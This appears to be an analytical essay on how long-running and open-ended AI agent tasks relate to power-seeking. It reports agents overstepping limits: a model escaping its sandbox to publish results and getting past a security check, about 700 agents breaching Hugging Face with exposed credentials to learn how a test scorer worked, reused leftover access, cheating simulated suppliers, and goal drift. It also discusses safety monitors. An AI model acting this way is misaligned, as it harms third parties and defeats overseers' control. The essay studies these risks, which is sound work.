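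Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that the estimates come from a random 0.1 percent of individual users, drawn from those who let OpenAI train on their requests. OpenAI's counting method also inflates the growth somewhat. It counts anyone who has made a single long request, and people who use Codex more are more likely to have made one, even if the kind of work they ask for stays the same. If one request in 200 is worth more than eight hours, about 2 percent of people who make four requests will have made such a request, compared with about 26 percent of people who make 60. Requests per person would have to rise fifteenfold to explain the whole increase this way, so longer tasks probably account for some of it.

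Most of these requests seem to have a definite end. Johnston and colleagues describe users asking Codex to fix bugs, restructure code, check changes, draft documents and analyse data. Anthropic's customers also asked for long pieces of work. The Decoder reports, from Anthropic's records for November 2025, that Claude succeeded at roughly 60 percent of customers' tasks of under an hour and about 45 percent of those of more than five hours. The gap may be small only because people choose long tasks that suit the model.

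The heaviest use comes from running many agents at once. More than 10 percent of Codex users have three or more agents working simultaneously at some point each week. At OpenAI, the top 1 percent of daily users ran at least 71 hours of agent work a day in early June, according to another post by Vaughan (2026), which is equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. TechRadar reports that the median researcher at OpenAI spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October, up from $1,500 in September. All of these numbers could rise even if every request stayed bounded and fairly short.

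One Codex feature comes closer to a lasting objective. Since 21 May, any user has been able to give Codex a goal that it pursues in a loop without a new prompt for each step. Vaughan links this to the growth in eight-hour tasks. As with Cherny's loops, whether a run has an end depends on the goal the user types.

### Standing mandates in ordinary use

People already give agents objectives with no completion point, mostly modest ones. The table compares several, and adds Vending-Bench 2, a simulated business, because its objective resembles the one a real shop might have:

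| Mandate | Objective | End | Who can stop it | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agent (OpenClaw) | Whatever the owner asks for by chat | Depends on the request | The owner | The owner's budget, what the agent can reach, and when it must ask |
| Morning brief (Codex) | Summarise the calendar and urgent email every day | None | The user | It sends a summary and the user decides what to do |
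| Server checks | Report whether systems are running | None | The customer | Mostly low-risk actions |
| Cryptocurrency trading | Make a profit | None visible | The customer | The money in the account |
| Andon Market (Luna) | Open a store and turn a profit | The lease ends after three years | Andon Labs | $100,000, automatic monitoring, and staff who can step in |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Make as much money as possible | One simulated year | The testers | $500 to start, and no real money |

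Anthropic sees only fragments of its customers' systems, so the entries for server checks and trading are partly inference.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It came out in November 2025, and by August 2026 more than 370,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub. For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between January and April. They used a language model to pick out 73,093 first-person accounts and code each one for what the writer cared about, whether they got it, and which part of the agent it concerned.

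The writers' concerns clustered around the conditions they had set for the agent, such as what it could spend, what it could reach, what it recorded and when it had to ask permission. They thought hard about these limits and were often disappointed by them. The quality of the underlying model was less prominent than its share of the posts would suggest. Writers were satisfied in 67.7 percent of posts about how well the agent had done a task, 34.7 percent of posts about the burden on their money and other resources, and 10.7 percent of posts about risk. The last figure was almost bound to be low, because people seldom post about a risk that didn't bother them. Reddit users who write about OpenClaw are also keener on agents than most people. Ma and colleagues don't classify what the writers asked for, so the study can't show how many gave the agent a job with no end.

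Cost discourages people from giving agents tasks with no end. An agent has to reread its instructions and history every time it acts. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, agents process about five times as many tokens as people do, but Inc. Russia reports that more than 85 percent of the agents' tokens are context the model has already processed. If each check by a personal agent cost two cents, checking hourly would cost about $175 a year, and checking every minute about $10,500. An owner who notices the bill will probably make the agent check less often or give it a narrower job.

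The clearest example in an ordinary product is the daily automation in Codex. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes setting it up with a single click, after which Codex sends a morning brief covering the user's calendar, important unread email and anything else that needs attention. Non-technical staff at Anthropic have personal agents that do similar work. The task continues until the user cancels it, but each day only that day's brief matters, so the agent has little reason to plan far ahead. It does have a little discretion in each brief, because it decides what else needs attention.

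Anthropic found several such mandates among its customers' tool calls, and scored groups of similar calls for autonomy and risk on a scale of 1 to 10. Automatic checks that a system is still running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Watching an inbox and alerting people to urgent messages scored 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. These agents work almost entirely alone, but they only monitor and report. Their mandate would be more worrying if the customer also gave them a budget and made them responsible for keeping the system running through the next quarter.

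Trading for profit is closer to the objectives in the power-seeking arguments. One group of calls involved agents trading cryptocurrency for profit on their own, with an autonomy score of 7.7 and a risk score of 2.2. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real. How long-term such an objective is depends partly on what the owner does with the gains. If the owner withdraws them every week, the agent has no more to trade with next year than it has today. If the owner leaves them in the account, the agent can use them to earn more, so it accumulates resources by doing its job. It still can't lose more than the amount in the account unless it can borrow.

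Researchers who test always-on assistants still mostly give them tasks with a defined end. *π-Bench* (2026) simulates five people in different jobs, each of whom works with an agent over 20 sessions. Files and preferences carry over between sessions, and some sessions can start from an automatic signal rather than a user message. But each session has one task and a checklist, and it ends once the agent has dealt with everything the user left unsaid. In Dou and colleagues' terms, these are bounded tasks in a long-lived setting. The best model worked out or asked about roughly two-thirds of the users' unstated needs.

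### Businesses that agents run for profit

Anthropic's office shop has since grown into a series of larger experiments. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, and could pay Andon Labs a fee to do the physical work. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the experiments spread to stores and cafes within about a year. One machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

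Luna's shop has the most open objective of the real cases. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after about five months, the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had a little over $60,000 left of its original $100,000. Andon Labs also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the model. If the budget doesn't already include that bill, the total loss is about $60,000, close to the $62,000 loss that another account reported after four months. Rent is $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the lease, so Luna can run the shop for the full term only if the shop earns much more or Andon Labs adds money.

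Andon Labs can intervene at any time. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a system that continuously compares Luna's actions with its instructions and alerts the company when it breaks a rule. Staff can then step in through Slack. The company has intervened several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. The shop's workers are formally Andon Labs' employees, with guaranteed pay.

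So far, people have had to prompt Luna more than restrain it. Its objective spans years, but within a few months it lost track of the attendance policy it had written when the shop opened, and it kept on an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended letting the employee go only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for existing policies, and people reviewed and carried out the decision.

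Agents do far better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) gives the latest results. Starting with $500, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, GPT-6 Sol $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. The older Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, so newer models don't always do better.

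This is the objective from the preparation example, in which an agent tries to produce as much as possible within a fixed window. An agent that understands it should invest early and then sell off its stock before the last day, since only cash counts. A shop owner who hopes to be trading next year would want to keep the shop stocked in December. The test measures whether a model can stay organised for a simulated year, but its objective ends on a date that the owner of a real business wouldn't choose.

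The models also cheated their simulated suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money, although Luna has been lenient with its staff. An owner who wants more profit may have a reason to choose a model that behaves worse.

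In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete to make the most profit in the real world. The objective has no completion point, and the models choose their own businesses, one of which offers same-day funeral programmes. By December, the 15 businesses on the benchmark's page had made 12 sales and lost about $2,700 in total, though some may have only just opened. With sums this small, nobody is likely to want the profits badly enough to remove the models' limits, but the experiment shows how easy it is to give a model an open-ended objective.

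### Whether scope is widening faster than length

In Claude Code, the scope of delegated work, meaning the range of tasks people hand over and the range of people who do so, has widened faster than the typical stretch of unbroken work has lengthened. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent. Deploying and running software rose from 14 to 21 percent, and writing documents and analysing data roughly doubled, from about 10 to 20 percent. Management, sales and law were the fastest-growing occupations outside software. Over much of the same period, the median turn length barely changed.

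Codex shows the same spread. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (June 2026) put knowledge workers at about 20 percent of more than five million weekly users and said their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that the number of weekly users in companies' legal departments had grown 108-fold since February, compared with fivefold in engineering. Such multiples make growth look larger in departments that started with few users. For example, a legal team that goes from one user to 108 has added 107 people, while an engineering division that goes from 1,000 to 5,000 has added 4,000.

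Tasks have also grown longer, measured by the time a person would need to do them, though length has probably grown less than scope. The share of individual Codex users with a request worth more than eight hours of human work rose ten- to twelvefold in about five months. The number of users in companies' marketing, recruiting, sales and legal departments has grown 26- to 108-fold since February. Both increases started from low bases, and heavier use explains part of the rise in long requests, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Judging from the cases above, the time horizon of objectives lags behind both length and scope. Most standing mandates in those cases concern today's email or the next server check, and the few that concern next year's profit are mostly experiments by one company.

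The wider scope could still lead to more open-ended assignments, even if no single task gets longer. Software work comes in pieces that someone merges and closes, whereas the work of a sales team or help desk never finishes. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, reported by Inc. Russia, companies were expanding their use of agents mainly in low-risk, repetitive work with a quick payoff, such as customer support. A support agent can work indefinitely, but it handles problems that each come to an end, and it gains little from planning ahead if it is responsible only for the current problem. About 15 percent of the executives described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, and 42 percent were still testing a small number. At the technology company Cisco, each manager has a token budget and can switch off an agent that isn't worth its cost.

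Agent use has grown in office work, but consumers still rarely use agents to order a ride or a meal. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reports near-zero use on those services.

Agents have already contributed to plans that reach years ahead. OpenAI says product teams at the airline Virgin Atlantic used its tools to do weeks of competitor research in hours, and that the results helped shape a five-year digital strategy. The agents only did the research, and the airline's managers remained responsible for the five-year objective. If the airline later asked an agent to keep the strategy up to date and act on it, the agent would have a five-year objective too, even if the work took only a few minutes a week.

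## Whether agents overstep more on longer tasks

A five-year objective is more worrying than a five-minute one only if it makes an agent more likely to take access, money or influence without authorisation. To test this, researchers could give one agent tasks of different lengths but equal difficulty, and count how often it overstepped in two versions of each task, one with a fixed target, such as "get this program's running time under ten seconds", and one that is open-ended, such as "keep making this program faster".

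Oversteps would have to be counted per action, because a longer run gives an agent more chances to overstep. Only a rising rate per action would show that longer work changes how the agent behaves. What the agent takes also matters. Borrowing a password to finish today's job breaks a rule, but collecting passwords for next year fits the power-seeking argument.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff began using a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models that ran into a restriction stopped and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying. When it worked on the NanoGPT contest, it was told to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's rules call for posting them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment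 and published them there. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security check blocked it, it got past the check and told the user what it was doing.

OpenAI thinks long runs bring risks that short ones don't. A persistent model has more chances to take unwanted actions, and a safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss a series of acceptable steps toward an unacceptable result. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. After it trained the model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer.

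The memory problem is the only one of these in which a longer run changes the agent itself. The NanoGPT case compares different models on the same task, so it shows that a more persistent model will overstep where others give up. OpenAI doesn't report how often the same model oversteps on short runs and on long ones.

OpenAI paused access to the model, added a monitor that reviews whole runs and can halt them, and replayed some of the earlier cases. The monitor caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than the old safeguards had, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. In one of these, the model found that a resource had disappeared and began looking around on its user's other machines without a good reason. It also tried and failed to get into machines belonging to the user's colleagues. In another, its commands had stopped responding, so it tried to shut down every process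 it could on the machine, but that command timed out before it ran. Neither action would have gained the model anything it could use later.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that post on 20 July, the day it concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that the agent should use only that flaw and would fail if it used any other approach. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

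From 8 July, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some reached the internet and found login credentials that other people had left exposed. About 700 agents took part in the attack between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. METR attributes about 95 percent of the agents to an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and most of the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

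METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruits. An agent could have several motives:

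| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long records, and they warn that the AI agents they relied on made errors and may have described the attackers too charitably. Still, 97 of the 100 were classified as having the same motive, so the finding about the scorer would hold even if a fair number of the classifications were wrong.

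METR found that agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task, and one noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This contradicts Fortune (2026), which had suggested in July that the models hadn't known they were hacking and may not have considered their work cheating. One agent refused to join the attack because it judged the attack malicious, but such doubts rarely changed what an agent did.

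### A bounded task with no reachable end

Each ExploitGym task was bounded, since an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer and nothing it did later could raise its score. An agent can therefore have a reason to gather access that nobody gave it even without a long-term objective. Turner and Tadepalli's example from Montezuma's Revenge, which also had a bounded objective, supports the same conclusion.

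Many of these tasks were impossible, unlike most bounded work. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be attacked through the named flaw, and OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. A completion point normally limits which resources are worth acquiring, but not when the agent has no legitimate way to reach it. An agent with days of budget left on an impossible task would lose nothing on that task by looking elsewhere for a solution.

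In the example of the shop that could spend ten days looking for cheaper suppliers, the search paid off only over a horizon longer than 30 days. If the shop had been earning nothing to begin with, the search would have paid off after the tenth day. A long horizon gives an agent a reason to invest even when its ordinary work is going well, but a blocked agent has that reason on almost any horizon.

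So a long-term objective can't be the only condition that matters. The agents needed a long run, since the attack came three days after they began communicating, but they didn't need a long-term objective. An objective spanning years would have made the same access more valuable, particularly to an agent that could expect to use it again.

Some agents also worked for results they would never see. METR describes agents near the end of their budgets that agreed to experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, and others that arranged for information about the scorer to reach the group after they had submitted. Their assigned tasks gave them no reason to care about the group. This behavior resembles the beyond-episode goals Carlsmith describes, and it is some evidence that agents bring their own goals to the tasks people give them.

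This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Many of the volunteers thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they were giving up little. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which could explain why they treated messages from strangers as instructions. The group also had a short-term goal, a passing score on a test that would end within days.

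However, what the agents gained could outlast their runs. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. So access can accumulate in a shared system even if every agent using it has a short task.

### Length, difficulty and opportunity

OpenAI compared agents with different limits on how much they could reason, which is the closest its report comes to testing the effect of task length. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to probe their environment and join the message board. But they also had more time to find the board, so the comparison can't show whether they were more willing to overstep at any given moment.

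Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93 percent were among the 198 that no model had solved, so each of those was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Hard tasks also kept agents working longer, because these models rarely gave up. Difficulty may therefore explain part of any link between length and overstepping.

Two cases from OpenAI's training runs help a little to separate the effect of task length from that of obstacles, because the tasks were small. One agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site so that it showed a particular time. Writing the post would take a person a few minutes, but the site had no way to set the time, so the agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time. Another agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't reach, and it tried to break through to the internet.

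Training rewarded the agent that changed the time. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. If developers keep training agents on tasks with hidden faults, agents could become more likely to overstep on both short and long tasks. Longer tasks probably contain more of these faults because they depend on more files, logins and websites, any of which can be missing.

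METR's other work suggests the same but doesn't settle the question. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), agents cheated in at least 16 percent of their successful runs on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. Those tasks are also among the hardest that METR sets, so the cheating may be due to their difficulty rather than their length.

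The 700 attackers also shouldn't be counted as 700 separate decisions to overstep. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in, most of them soon after one agent found a way in. If the first few agents had failed, the count might have been close to zero. A test of the effect of task length would have to isolate its agents from one another, or one discovery could inflate the rate of overstepping across a whole group of runs.

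After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT's customers get. The conditions around a task can therefore greatly change an agent's conduct even when its objective stays the same, so it is risky to compare incidents from tests with few safeguards to the behaviour of agents in ordinary use.

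### Whether long runs lose the thread

The power-seeking argument needs an agent that pursues one aim consistently, and long runs may make that harder. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

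One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software problems and questions about safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This wasn't only because harder questions take longer, since among attempts at the same question, the longer half was substantially more incoherent, though about as accurate. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model but Sonnet 4, so the problem seems to be runs that drift off course, and a larger budget may help a model correct itself.

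As models got larger, they became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

However, the right answers to their tasks were clear, and they expect bias to dominate when training rewards the wrong thing. The attack on Hugging Face fits that case well. Training had rewarded agents for getting results by unintended means, and hundreds of them then sought the same information for the same reason, though their methods varied a great deal. The study also couldn't measure bias on open-ended goals, which have no right answer to compare against, and the models it tested are much less capable than the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

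Agents can also lose their original goal during a run, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received emails and news articles that encouraged it to pursue the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The drift score is how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that the agent invested according to its original goal. An agent that invested 80 percent that way without the pressure and 60 percent with it would score 0.2.

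Agents told to maximise profit drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when the prompt only stated the goal, while those told to cut emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. If models generally favoured profit, the agents told to cut emissions should have drifted more than the others. A prompt that stressed the goal reduced the drift significantly, and the best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

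Another version of the experiment is more relevant to the worry about power. The agent had to make money first, as a step toward its real goal of reducing emissions, and then switch back. The longer it had spent making money, the more it failed to return to the original goal. An agent running a business could likewise keep pursuing money in place of its original goal without ever deciding that money was valuable. Arike and colleagues found evidence that the drift was partly caused by imitation, since agents copied patterns in their own record more as it grew. The drift could therefore just as easily lead an agent to keep doing something useless.

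Drift and incoherence would make an agent a poor long-term planner, but they don't make it safe. An agent that forgets a restriction but can still tell its objective from the unfinished work would behave much like one that had decided to ignore the restriction. OpenAI's finding about forgotten instructions suggests that this already happens.

### Which account fits which case

An agent that takes access to finish a bounded task is doing what instrumental convergence predicts, on a small scale. What separates overzealous completion from the power-seeking that people fear is whether the agent wants the access for anything beyond the task. With that as the dividing line, the cases fall out roughly as follows:

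| Case | When the assignment ends | What the agents sought | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT results on GitHub | When the results are in | A way to publish | Overzealous completion |
| Other systems' private solutions | When the problem is solved | The answers | Overzealous completion, by cheating |
| Post with a set time | When the post is right | Control of one machine | Overzealous completion |
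| Exploring other machines, trying to shut down every process | When the user's job is done | Nothing the job needed | Plain error |
| Hugging Face | On submission | The scorer's workings, and access of wider use | Overzealous completion, with some power-seeking |
| Simulated vending business | After a simulated year | Money, partly by cheating suppliers | Overzealous pursuit of a year-long objective |
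| Luna's shop | When the lease ends, if then | Very little | Plain error |

The Hugging Face attack is the hardest case to classify. In a Planned Obsolescence post, one of the investigators called it a major warning shot. A commenter on the post suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task. That explanation fits the agents' interest in the scorer, but it fits less well with the 66 agents that showed a broader interest in credentials or infrastructure, and with agents that aimed to make the whole group more capable.

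The attack wound down before anyone could see whether those agents would have stopped once they had what they needed. A large share of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs.

In the table, agents with longer objectives don't consistently overstep more. Luna has the longest objective and has mostly been too passive, while agents given a single test question broke into another company. But these agents also differ in model, training and tools. OpenAI could make a cleaner comparison by running its existing test in a secure environment with isolated copies of one model. It could give them only solvable tasks, with short and long budgets, and tell half of them to stop at the first success and the other half to keep looking for more.
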